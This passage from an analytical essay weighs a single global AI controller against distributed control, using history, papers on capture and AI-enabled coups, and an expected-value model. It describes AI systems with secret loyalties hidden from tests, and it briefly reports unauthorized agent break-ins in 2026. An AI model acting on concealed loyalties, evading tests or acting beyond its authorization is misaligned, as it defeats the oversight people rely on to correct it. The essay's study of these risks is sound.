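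### Why failure is worse at the top

Individual states go wrong too, sometimes terribly, but other states limit the damage, as Bostrom pointed out in his paper on singletons. A state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system may lose ground to competitors. Other states may invade or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and inventions from elsewhere may gradually reach it. More successful societies also give its people a model for reform or revolution. In East Germany, about three million people left before the government closed the border in Berlin in 1961, and those who stayed could see on West German television how their neighbours lived.

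A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, because it would have no neighbours. The legal scholar Ilya Somin points out in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017) that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by emigrating. The result could be lock-in, in which people can no longer change the regime or set of values they live under. A permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it. The careers organization 80,000 Hours writes in *Stable totalitarianism* that it could be as bad as extinction or worse.

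As a remedy, Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately maintain many different societies within itself, so that people could compare them and copy what worked. This would help against honest error, because a bad policy in one region would stand out against better ones elsewhere. It would help less against capture, because a singleton that can permit regional differences can also abolish them, and a new ruler with something to hide would have good reason to do so.

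Losing outside correction does not make every failure worse. An escaped superintelligence could be just as deadly in a distributed world, because other states might be no more able to stop it than a central authority would be. The loss also depends on how much the authority controls. If it governs only AI and its member states can still overrule it, then on every other subject people can still compare their government with others and emigrate if they prefer another.

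### Capture and succession

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered the worst form of capture, a totalitarian world government. In his account, totalitarian rulers try to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state. Most people do not want to change that much, so the rulers threaten them with harsh punishment and carry out the threats on a massive scale to make them credible. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century.

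Caplan wanted to know whether these governments were short-lived by nature or only by luck. His argument, which he summarized on the economics website Econlib (2005), runs roughly as follows:

1. A totalitarian regime outlives its founder only if later leaders are willing to use the same methods.
2. Later leaders have tended to be milder, partly because knowledge of freer and richer countries weakened their faith in the system.
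3. The regime cannot simply shut this knowledge out. If its future leaders learn nothing from the outside world, it falls dangerously behind its rivals.
4. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, and there would be no freer country for its future leaders to learn about. It could therefore last much longer.

The Soviet Union fits this account best. The government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991 under Mikhail Gorbachev. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2010) that Gorbachev's generation were not ruthless enough to keep power, and that Stalin in the same position would have murdered a few million people and survived.

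But the outside world may not explain why Stalin's successors were milder. They began releasing prisoners within weeks of his death, when they had hardly had time to learn anything new about the West. They also had a motive at home, because Stalin had killed many of their colleagues and none of them wanted to be the next victim. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, an online discussion of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, includes the suggestion of another internal cause, that dictators get rid of anyone almost as ruthless as they are, so only milder people are left to succeed them. Both internal causes would still operate under a world government.

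In China, the example of other countries probably mattered more. Deng Xiaoping, who came to power after Mao Zedong died in 1976, visited Japan and Singapore in 1978 and saw how far ahead they were. He let people resume relatively normal lives and moved towards a market economy, but he kept political control. According to The New York Review of Books, he could reasonably hope in the 1980s to modernize China without fundamental concessions to political reformers. In 1989 he sent the army against demonstrators. The party still rules China, so a regime can become less harsh without losing power.

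Foreign armies overthrew the Nazis after twelve years and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia after four, before either regime reached a succession. Both cases support the view that the outside world limits tyranny, but it did so by force, not by making the next generation of leaders more moderate.

North Korea is the hardest case to interpret. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, and the regime has softened little even though power has passed from father to son twice. The country is extremely isolated, which fits Caplan's view that isolation preserves a regime. Yet it has fallen far behind South Korea without collapsing, so pressure from rival states may be weaker than he supposed. The contributor who thought dictators remove their most ruthless rivals suggested that a family dynasty can choose an equally brutal heir. Another participant doubted that choosing heirs from within a family would produce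 brutal rulers so reliably.

Five cases are too few to settle the matter, but they make it likely that a worldwide tyranny would last longer than a national one, since there would be no foreign armies to end it. It might not last forever, though, because leaders would still die and their successors might still want a safer and easier life.

Caplan's argument about succession also leaves open how likely a controller is to become totalitarian. On Econlib (2008), he described how exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the reason for creating a world government, which then turns totalitarian. At the time, he did not think AI was clearly a greater threat to anyone's life than air travel. People who think AI is dangerous will not accept that their fears are exaggerated, but they still have reason to take his warning seriously, because a would-be dictator can use a real emergency as an excuse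 at least as well as a false one.

Caplan argues that the main purpose of totalitarian violence is to remake human nature. A controller with a mandate to prevent dangerous AI would have no need to do that, so it is less likely to become totalitarian on its own. But Caplan also thought that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. Someone who captured the controller and only wanted to stay in charge could therefore rule with much less bloodshed, and might provoke less resistance.

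The usual safeguard against capture is democratic control, and Bostrom allows that the inhabitants of a singleton or their elected representatives could decide its goals. Somin objects that voters already know too little about what national governments do, and would know even less about a world government. Very large electorates do seem able to control their governments. India has nearly a billion registered voters, who have repeatedly voted governments out of office. But Indian voters have two advantages that people under a singleton might lack. They can compare their country with others, and a government that refused to leave office would have to rely on soldiers and officials who might not obey it.

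### How AI could make capture easier

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet officials opposed to Gorbachev's reforms tried to seize power and sent tanks into Moscow. An elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup failed within three days. Refusal does not always work. In Beijing in 1989, a general refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators, but the government found other commanders who would.

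Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this limit on rulers, even in established democracies. They describe three ways in which a small group, or one person, could take power:

- Open loyalty: leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
- Secret loyalty: the people who build an AI make it loyal to them in a way that tests do not reveal, and it acts on that loyalty after others have come to depend on it.
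- Exclusive access: a few people have sole use of AI that is far better than humans at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

All of these would be easier inside a central controller. It would probably use AI to monitor the world's computers, and perhaps to enforce its orders. If it were also the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI, its senior staff would have exclusive access to it by design, and few outside experts would be able to check its systems for secret loyalties.

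AI systems might refuse an illegal order too, if their developers trained them to. Davidson and his co-authors want AI projects to set and enforce rules against such misuse, look for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several other parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. Having several suppliers matters because copies of one model will probably all obey or all refuse, whereas a ruler who needs a thousand officers has to worry that some of them will refuse.

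A ruler who replaced people with AI would also have to trust it. A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for disloyal AI systems to take power for themselves, because no humans would be left in a position to control them. The summer's break-in at Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted without the company's authorization, suggests that this trust would be premature today. A prudent would-be dictator might therefore wait, but a reckless one might go ahead and could then lose power to the AI.

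### One AI project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) is the closest thing to a detailed comparison of central and distributed control. It addresses the smaller question of whether the United States and its allies should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The paper considers racing, concentration of power and information security.

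A single project would end most racing among Western companies. But regulation could also slow that race, and competition has some good effects because rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is less clear. The United States could increase its lead by combining all Western computing power, which would give it more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects and speed up, or try to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. Pausing might also be politically harder if Americans had accepted the merger in order to beat China.

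A single project would concentrate power further. No other Western laboratory would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its wrongdoing, and the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI. The project would also be closer to the US government. Its founders could build in safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, or forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson consider such safeguards weaker than real competition. A monopoly can abandon a policy once it is powerful enough, whereas a company with rivals must keep improving its service to survive.

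The main information security concern is theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would also be a more tempting target and might face more serious attacks sooner. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would be more likely to keep the weights from weaker groups than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have more reason to try.

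They mainly conclude that nobody should be confident that centralizing would be good. Their tentative best guess is that it would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They add that a well-designed project of either kind would be much better than a badly designed one, and that the quality of the design matters more than the number of projects.

Critics can object that this gives too little weight to AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power. Hadshar and Davidson say they put the chance of doom from AI with the wrong goals at under 10%, lower than many others do, and acknowledge that takeover or the spread of world-ending technologies might outweigh everything else. The estimate of takeover risk could determine whether centralizing is worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that centralizing removes a tenth of the takeover risk but adds two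 percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Centralizing is then a mistake if the takeover risk is 10%, because it removes one point of risk and adds two, but worthwhile if the takeover risk is 50%, because it removes five points and adds two.

They would answer that merging Western projects would not reduce takeover risk much, because it would intensify the race with China. A global controller that China had joined would end that race, so it could do far more to prevent a takeover. It would also concentrate power much further and leave no comparable project to expose or resist it. Their verdict therefore does not apply directly to a global controller, because the main benefit and the main harm would both be larger.

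### Honest error on a world scale

A controller could also do great harm even if everyone in it were honest. It might ban a technology that people badly need, or ban the safer way of building AI and leave developers with the more dangerous one.

Whether a single decision-maker makes this kind of mistake more harmful depends on the technology. Suppose that anyone who judges a new technology has a 10% chance of being wrong, and compare one controller with twenty states that judge independently. If the technology is safe and valuable, at least one of the twenty states is almost certain to allow it, and the others can then copy that state. With one controller, there is a 10% chance that nobody gets it. If the technology could destroy the world, a single controller is safer, because it has a 10% chance of wrongly allowing the technology, while the chance that at least one of the twenty states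 does so is 88%. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. Both gaps would be smaller if the states' mistakes were correlated. Advanced AI is hard to regulate partly because it could be both kinds of technology at once, since some uses might save millions of lives and others might end humanity.

The Soviet ban on genetics was a mistake that outsiders helped to correct. In 1948 the Soviet government outlawed genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the existence of genes. Scientists in other countries carried on, and within five years two of them in Cambridge had worked out the structure of DNA. When Soviet biologists could study genetics openly again in the mid-1960s, they had almost two decades of foreign research to learn from. If Lysenko's supporters had controlled science everywhere, that research would not have existed, and it would have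 been harder to prove them wrong.

Regulators also have a reason to ban too much. People blame them for disasters they allowed, but seldom for cures that their bans prevented. Under a worldwide ban, people could not look to a country without one to see what they were missing. A temporary ban could become permanent if the controller required proof of safety before lifting it and the ban prevented the research needed for that proof.

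Bostrom regards a permanent end to invention as an existential catastrophe, but a ban on superintelligence alone would be much narrower. People could still do most kinds of science and improve their lives in other ways. The loss from a hundred-year ban would also be small compared with the value of a future that could last millions of years. The ban would be an existential catastrophe only if nobody could ever lift it and most of the future's potential value depended on superintelligence or something else the ban prevented.

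### Leak

A leak could happen if developers hid a project, a powerful member state protected one of its own, or the controller's experts wrongly approved an unsafe system. The danger could also come from the controller's own AI, if someone stole it or the staff lost control of it.

A leak counts against the controller only to the extent that the controller raises the risk of catastrophe. If that risk is 20% without a controller and 5% with one, the controller has reduced it, even though it might still fail. But a controller could increase the risk, for example by gathering the most capable systems and the best researchers in one organization and then pushing ahead because it no longer feared competitors or critics. The AI break-ins of 2026 all began in tests run by or for the developers, so inspectors who looked only for secret projects elsewhere would have missed them.

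### Collapse

No government lasts forever, and a central controller could break up because members stopped paying for it, a large state left, or factions fought over it. States might then be worse off than if it had never existed, because after relying on it for decades they might have disbanded their own inspectors and closed their safety institutes. Similarly, countries sensibly stopped routine vaccination against smallpox after it was eradicated, so most people alive today would have no immunity if the virus returned.

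Dangerous AI might also have become much cheaper to build by the time a controller failed. Suppose the controller stopped dangerous AI projects but allowed computers and algorithms to improve, and the cost of building a given system halved every two years. After twenty years, the system would cost about a thousandth as much. Many small groups could then afford a project that was once affordable only to a few large companies, and all of them could start as soon as the controller was gone.

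If a global controller collapsed, somebody would also inherit its weapons and AI systems. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, thousands of its nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The three countries gave them up within five years, after negotiations with Russia and the United States. Because the controller had been global, there might be no outside power to broker such an agreement.

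States could protect themselves against the controller's collapse by keeping their own inspectors, experts and emergency plans while it existed. This would cost money, and governments tend to cut spending on dangers that seem to have passed. Keeping armed forces as well would help states cope with a collapse, but it would also make it easier for them to defy the controller and so cause one.

### War and sabotage during set-up

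Bostrom's warning about creating a singleton by force applies especially to powerful states. A state that expects a controller to become too strong to resist has its best chance of stopping it while it is still weak. The state might attack even if it would have preferred peace under the old arrangement, because that arrangement is no longer available. It might also race to build superintelligence before inspectors arrive, or sabotage the data centres of whoever is leading the effort. Hadshar and Davidson consider a blockade of Taiwan possible in response to a merger among Western companies alone. Caplan doubts that anyone could create a world government without a third world war.

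States would have less reason to attack the controller if they had joined by consent and helped run it. An inspectorate without its own force would also threaten them less than an agency that could overthrow a government. But major powers may not consent in ordinary times. Bostrom notes that the two most ambitious attempts at limited world government, the League of Nations and the UN, both grew out of world wars. If a controller had to wait for a disaster, governments might design it hastily and give it emergency powers that are hard to take back later.

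### The incentives of a global state

Some critics think a global state would increase existential risk even if it came about peacefully. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes this case against the kind of surveillance and policing that Bostrom describes. It compares a global state to a powerful AI, which may seek power as a means to whatever goals it has, and whose makers may have failed to give it the right goals.

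A state that must prevent every dangerous invention has to stay in power to do so. Many people would resent its surveillance, so it would have to suppress dissent, and it might blame unpopular minorities for its failures. It would also have a reason to hold back economic change. Europe's feudal order was stable for centuries, until a new class of merchants and industrialists became rich and demanded political influence. A ruling group that feared such newcomers could use its power over technology to stop harmless inventions too.

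The essay also predicts that a global state would develop dangerous technologies itself. The surveillance Bostrom describes would need AI, and his global institution might keep nuclear weapons in case a region tried to break away. To stay ahead of its subjects, the state might look for new weapons and stop anyone else from developing defences against them.

Finally, the essay questions whether a global state would solve the problems used to justify it. Governments that could tax pollution at home often subsidize fossil fuels and wasteful farming instead, because a few groups gain a lot while the cost to each other person is small. A world government could spread the cost of such subsidies over billions of people, who would have even less reason to notice each one.

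The history in the essay supports a more limited conclusion, that states can be extremely dangerous. The essay lists some of the deadliest events on record, including the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and mass killing by Communist governments. But these events all happened in a world of many states, and some were wars between rivals, which a world government might have prevented. The essay answers that civil wars can be as deadly as wars between countries, and that a global state would still have enemies within its borders.

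The prediction about weapons is also open to doubt. Rival states build weapons largely because they fear one another, so a secure global state would have less need of them. The argument is stronger for surveillance, which the state would need even without rivals. Subsidies for polluters are weak evidence of what a global state would do about superintelligence. Politicians can gain from a subsidy and leave others to suffer the pollution, but an AI catastrophe would kill them too. Even a corrupt global ruler would have a strong reason to stop other people's dangerous AI projects, though he might take risks with his own.

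One reader replied that Bostrom only analyses the measures the essay says he advocates. The essay's author accepts that some international control of specific dangerous technologies could be worthwhile, and gives the restraint of nuclear weapons as an example. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much an authority would have to control. The essay's objections are much weaker against an authority that watches only chip factories and large data centres, but they would apply almost in full to one that also had to watch individuals.

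## What expected value says

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A coin toss that pays $100 for heads and nothing for tails has an expected value of $50. People who reason this way choose the option with the highest expected value. To compare a central controller with a distributed world, they need a probability and a value for each option's main outcomes.

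### The model

A simple model of the choice needs three probabilities:

- P is the probability of an AI catastrophe if there is no controller.
- q is the probability that the controller turns bad, for example because a dictator captures it, and that nobody can put it right.
- r is the probability of a leak, meaning an AI catastrophe despite the controller.

The model also needs a value for each outcome. Extinction counts as 0, and for simplicity every AI catastrophe in the model causes extinction. A good distributed future is one without an AI catastrophe, and it counts as 1. The 1 is only a unit of measurement, so such a future may still contain wars and national dictatorships. Vs is the value of a future under a controller that works well, and Vb is the value under one that has turned bad. A negative value means the future is worse than extinction.

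A distributed world avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − P, so

EV(distributed) = 1 − P.

A controller avoids a leak with probability 1 − r. If it does, the future is worth Vs with probability 1 − q and Vb with probability q, so

EV(controller) = (1 − r)[(1 − q)Vs + qVb].

Suppose, purely for illustration, that P is 20%, q is 10%, r is zero, Vs is 0.9 and Vb is 0. Vs is below 1 because even an honest controller would probably block some useful research and restrict some freedoms. The distributed world is then worth 0.80, and the controller is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

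That is nearly a tie, so a small change in any input can reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Distributed world | Controller | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.81 | Controller |
| Vb falls to −1 | 0.80 | 0.71 | Distributed world |
| r rises to 5% | 0.80 | 0.77 | Distributed world |
| q rises to 20% | 0.80 | 0.72 | Distributed world |
| Vs falls to 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.72 | Distributed world |
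| P falls to 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | Distributed world |
| P rises to 50% | 0.50 | 0.81 | Controller |

With a 5% chance of a leak, the controller is the worse option, even though it still cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by three-quarters. It adds a risk of its own, and the future is slightly poorer even if the controller behaves well. In the example, a leak probability of just over 1% cancels its advantage.

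*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, separates these two effects. An action's "existential impact" comes from changing the probability of an existential catastrophe, and its "trajectory impact" comes from changing how good the future is if no such catastrophe happens. In the example, a controller that turns bad is an existential catastrophe, because Vb is 0. The controller raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 80% to 90%, which adds 0.10 to expected value. It also makes the future 0.1 worse in the 90% of cases without a catastrophe, which lowers expected value by 0.09 and leaves the controller ahead by 0.01.

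### How much risk of a bad controller is acceptable

If there are no leaks, the two options are equally good when

Vs − q(Vs − Vb) = 1 − P.

Solving for q gives the break-even probability, q*:

q* = (Vs − (1 − P)) / (Vs − Vb).

The top of the fraction is what people gain from a controller that stays good, compared with a distributed world. The bottom is what they lose if a good controller turns bad. If q is below q*, the controller has the higher expected value. In the example, q* is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%.

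| Probability of AI catastrophe without a controller (P) | q* if Vb = 0.3 | q* if Vb = 0 | q* if Vb = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| 30% | 33% | 22% | 11% |
| 50% | 67% | 44% | 21% |

People who think an AI catastrophe is very likely should therefore accept a controller that is quite likely to go wrong. If P were 100%, a 47% chance of a bad controller would be acceptable under the model, even with Vb at −1. Caplan agrees in principle. In his chapter on the danger of a totalitarian world government, in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he says that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action. He doubts that premise, because few of the problems that people once called intolerable turned out to be so.

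### How bad a bad controller would be

Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about the controller because they assign different values to Vb. If Vb drops from 0.3 to −1, the acceptable risk falls by about two-thirds.

Caplan and 80,000 Hours both suggest that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would make Vb negative. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk, counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it closes off almost all of humanity's potential, even if it eventually ends. If it leaves humanity's chances intact, he calls it a dark age. By this standard, a thousand-year tyranny in a million-year history might reduce that history's value only a little, and Vb could be close to Vs. A tyranny that lasted until something else destroyed humanity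 would have a Vb near 0, or below 0 if most people under it had lives not worth living.

The answer also depends on who counts. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will probably prefer tyranny to extinction, because tyrannies leave most people alive. Even the Khmer Rouge, who killed a larger share of their population than any other totalitarian regime, left about three-quarters of Cambodians alive. For people who mind if future generations suffer but not if they are never born, a thousand years of misery could easily be worse than extinction. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent people from being born.

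Vb also has to average over many different futures. A permanent dictator might want to do good, do harm or pursue something else entirely, so *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that such a society's value could be anywhere from maximally bad to maximally good. Suppose nine out of ten bad controllers would produce a future worth 0.2 and the tenth would produce one worth −1. The average is 0.08. If the tenth future were worth −5, the average would be −0.32, so a small chance of an extremely cruel regime can outweigh a large chance of a merely incompetent or selfish one.

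### What a good controller would cost

A controller without leaks is worth at most Vs, unless Vb is higher, so it can't be worthwhile if P is below 1 − Vs. If Vs is 0.9, for example, it can be worthwhile only if P is above 10%, however honest the controller is.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which small terrorist groups can kill everyone on Earth with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the world 5% less valuable at all later times. In the model's notation, P is 1%, q and r are zero, and Vs is 0.95. The expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it.

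The example is an objection to Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Maxipok favours the world government because only the 1% matters under that rule. Maxipok would still be a good rule if nearly all possible futures were either almost worthless or almost as good as possible. A good controlled future would then be worth about 1, and q* in the main example would rise from 11% to 20%.

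One reason to believe this is that any reasonably good civilization might keep improving until it was close to ideal. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that people might never find out what is valuable, or might find out and not care, and that institutions they had already locked in might stop them from acting on what they learned. A lasting controller could be such an institution.

Another reason is that value may have an upper limit. Few people would trade a future in which a hundred billion people live free, happy and peaceful lives on a healthy planet for a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. This suggests that such a future already has a large share of the value of the best one. If so, a controller might be able to forbid superintelligence without losing much value. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a related result in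 an economic model. If nobody can reduce the risk of human extinction from AI to zero, a planner with a realistic dislike of risk would often prefer not to build AI that can do all valuable work better than humans. The result can reverse if there is no limit to how much better life gets as people become richer.

Vs depends even more on people's ideals if the controller ends most technological progress. Bostrom would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so for him Vs would be close to 0. Cremer and Kemp object that his definition would count both extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of sustainable, equal societies without major new technology as existential catastrophes. For someone who would be content with those societies, Vs could be close to 1.

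### Adding time

The model so far treats each danger as a single event. But a distributed world would face a new risk every year, whereas much of the risk from the controller might come at the start, when its founders decide who will run it and what powers it will have.

Let h be the yearly hazard rate without a controller, which is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Let s be the hazard rate with a controller, and let q now be a one-off probability that the controller turns bad at its founding. If we count a bad controller as a failure, the probability of avoiding failure for n years is (1 − h)^n for the distributed world and (1 − q)(1 − s)^n for the controller. The two are equal when

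n = ln(1 − q) / (ln(1 − h) − ln(1 − s)),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that h is 1%, s is 0.2% and q is 10%. The controller starts 10 percentage points behind the distributed world and overtakes it after about 13 years.

| Years | Distributed world has avoided failure | Controller has avoided failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 88.2% |
| 13 | 87.8% | 87.7% |
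| 50 | 60.5% | 81.4% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 73.7% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 12.2% |

At 1% a year, the distributed world reaches the main example's 20% risk after about 22 years. The controller's expected value also takes longer to overtake the distributed world's if a good controlled future is worth less than a good distributed one. With Vs at 0.9 and Vb at 0, it takes about 26 years instead of 13.

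If s is at least as high as h, the controller never catches up, because it starts behind and gains nothing afterwards. The result therefore depends on whether s would be low, which is hard to show for an institution that has never existed.

Treating q as a one-off risk may be too generous to central control. Caplan expects any move towards world government to begin democratically, but thinks the government would have at least a modest chance of becoming totalitarian later. That risk continues from year to year, so it belongs in s, the annual risk. If the founding is safe but the possibility of later capture raises s by 0.5 percentage points, the controller has about a 49% chance of avoiding failure for a century, compared with 74% if the added risk is instead a single 10% at the start. Term limits, audits and other safeguards that work year after year may therefore matter more than choosing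 good founders.

### The time of perils

The calculation also assumes that h stays the same. Many people who write about existential risk think instead that humanity is in a "time of perils". *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) defines this as a few centuries in which the risk of extinction is much higher than before, followed by a permanent fall to a very low level.

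Ord puts the probability of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, the chance of a catastrophe over a thousand years would be 84%. Humanity would survive for about five more centuries on average, and removing all the risk from the present century would add only one more. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this kind of reasoning to challenge the idea that reducing risk today has astronomical value. That idea holds only if the risk falls later, and he argues that hardly anyone has explained why it would, apart from vague appeals to growing wisdom.

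Jebari and Adler, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, answer that the world will probably develop a "world system of governance", which would lower the risk. They use the term for anything from a union of states with strong common institutions to a world state with a monopoly of force. Such a system would make war between great powers less likely, reduce the rivalry that leads them to rush dangerous weapons and technologies, and help them cooperate against pandemics and other common threats.

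Thorstad considered world unity and thought its benefit was too small to reassure anyone who believes the risk of extinction is high. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so a government responsible for everyone would have roughly 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction as the American government has. Jebari and Adler reply that the benefit would come mainly from ending the rivalry, not from making leaders care more. This is a good reply for dangers that rivalry causes, such as nuclear arsenals and races to build AI, but it is weaker for dangers that even a united world might create by mistake.

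Jebari and Adler say less about how far the risk would fall, which they call difficult to predict. Their evidence that the system would emerge and last comes from theories of international relations, whose supporters disagree about what form it would take. The political scientist Alexander Wendt expects a world state within about 200 years, while liberal theorists expect a dense web of trade, democracy and institutions. Jebari and Adler also count only extinction, so a permanent world dictatorship that kept everyone alive would count as a success. Their argument therefore supports a low s but gives no reason to expect a low q.

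If founding a controller carries a risk, its value depends heavily on how long the time of perils lasts. If the danger would pass after ten years anyway, a controller that reduced the annual hazard rate from 1% to 0.2% would prevent about 8 percentage points of risk, but founding it would add 10. If the danger would last for centuries, the controller would prevent far more risk than it added. A short time of perils is therefore an argument against a permanent controller, though a temporary one might still be useful if people could be sure of removing it.

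The example is also pessimistic compared with Ord's estimate. One in six per century is about 0.18% a year, which is below the 0.2% that the example assumes even with a controller. If h were 0.18% and the controller reduced it by the same proportion as in the example, it would take about 72 years to make up for a 10% risk at its founding. People who want a controller urgently therefore need to believe, as many of them do about AI, either that the risk is much higher than Ord thinks or that most of it will come within a few decades.

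### Published estimates

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of q for a controller that governs only AI. The closest figures are about permanent totalitarianism.

Caplan gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He described this as a guess based on everything he knew, and also gave probabilities that depend on what else happens:

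- 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall over that time.
- 25% if it falls to one.
- 3% if genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate and parents stay free to choose how to use it.
- 10% if the same technology comes with extensive government regulation.

Caplan considers political unity by far the most important cause of the risk, as the difference between 0.1% and 25% shows. He bases this view on his argument about succession, for which the historical evidence is mixed.

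80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* multiplies three rough guesses about the next century: a 25% chance that technology will make it possible for a ruler to stay in power permanently, a 25% chance that someone will try to use it for this, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. The product is about 0.3%. Errors multiply too, so if each guess were twice as high, the result would be eight times as high, or 2.5%.

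Most of the gap between Caplan's 5% and the 0.3% comes from the periods they cover. If Caplan's risk were the same in every century, 5% over ten centuries would be about 0.5% per century. The regimes also differ, since Caplan's has to rule the world for a thousand years, while the one 80,000 Hours has in mind could rule only part of the world but has to be permanent.

None of these figures is an estimate of q. An estimate of q must assume that the controller exists, and most of these figures do not. 80,000 Hours says its 5% is low partly because the rest of the world would resist, but a central controller might take away its ability to resist. Caplan's 25% comes closest, but it assumes one country that governs everything, and a controller might regulate only chips and data centres. His figure also covers a thousand years. If the risk were spread evenly, it would be less than 3% in the first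 century, but if most of it came soon after unification, most of the 25% would belong in q.

The result depends heavily on the choice of q. If q is 0.3% and the other inputs stay as in the main example, the controller is worthwhile when P is above about 10%. If q is 25%, P must be above about 33%, or about 58% if Vb is −1.

There are more estimates of P, and they disagree even more. People in the field often ask one another's "p(doom)", usually meaning the probability that AI causes human extinction this century. The answers Growiec and Prettner collected range from 0% (sceptics such as Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky), with Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%. Ord attributes about 10 of his 17 percentage points to AI. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the average forecast in February 2025 was a 9% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, about 8 percentage points of it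 from AI. This forecast may be too low, because forecasters who predict survival lose no points if everyone dies.

The best-known survey is by the research group AI Impacts, which questioned more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. It used four versions of a question about how likely outcomes as bad as human extinction were. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, the median answer in 2023 was 5% on three versions and 10% on the fourth. The averages were higher because a minority gave very high figures. The researchers answered well before the AI systems of 2026 existed.

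The wording of such questions can affect the answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed the point of view of people who fear extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worries them. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that extinction was not the main worry for most of them. The two surveys may be compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still mention something more immediate in answer to an open question.

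Some more recent surveys ask about a different kind of event. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave a probability of 62%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, gave 70%. A single airliner crash caused by AI could meet that condition, so neither figure helps much in estimating P.

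| Estimate | Event | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | Totalitarian world government that lasts at least 1,000 years | Starts within 1,000 years | 5% |
| Caplan, if all countries become one | The same | The same | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | A ruler uses technology to stay in power permanently | About a century | 0.3% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI | A century | About 10% |
| AI Impacts | Extinction or something similar because of AI | Depends on the question | 5% or 10% |
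| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | 62% |

If Vs is 0.9 and P is 5%, the controller is the worse choice even if it can never turn bad. If P is instead Hinton's 50% and Vb is 0, the controller is worthwhile for q up to 44%. The experts' estimates therefore differ enough to reverse the answer, and averaging them would hide this. P should also account for the treaties, regulators and defences that the distributed world would have, but the surveys did not ask researchers which of these they were assuming.

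### Objections to expected value

Cremer and Kemp accept expected value as a useful theoretical tool but object to how researchers use it for existential risk. One complaint is that it works worst where information about probabilities is poorest. They argue that a figure such as Ord's one in six looks scientific to the public, but its accuracy is hard to check.

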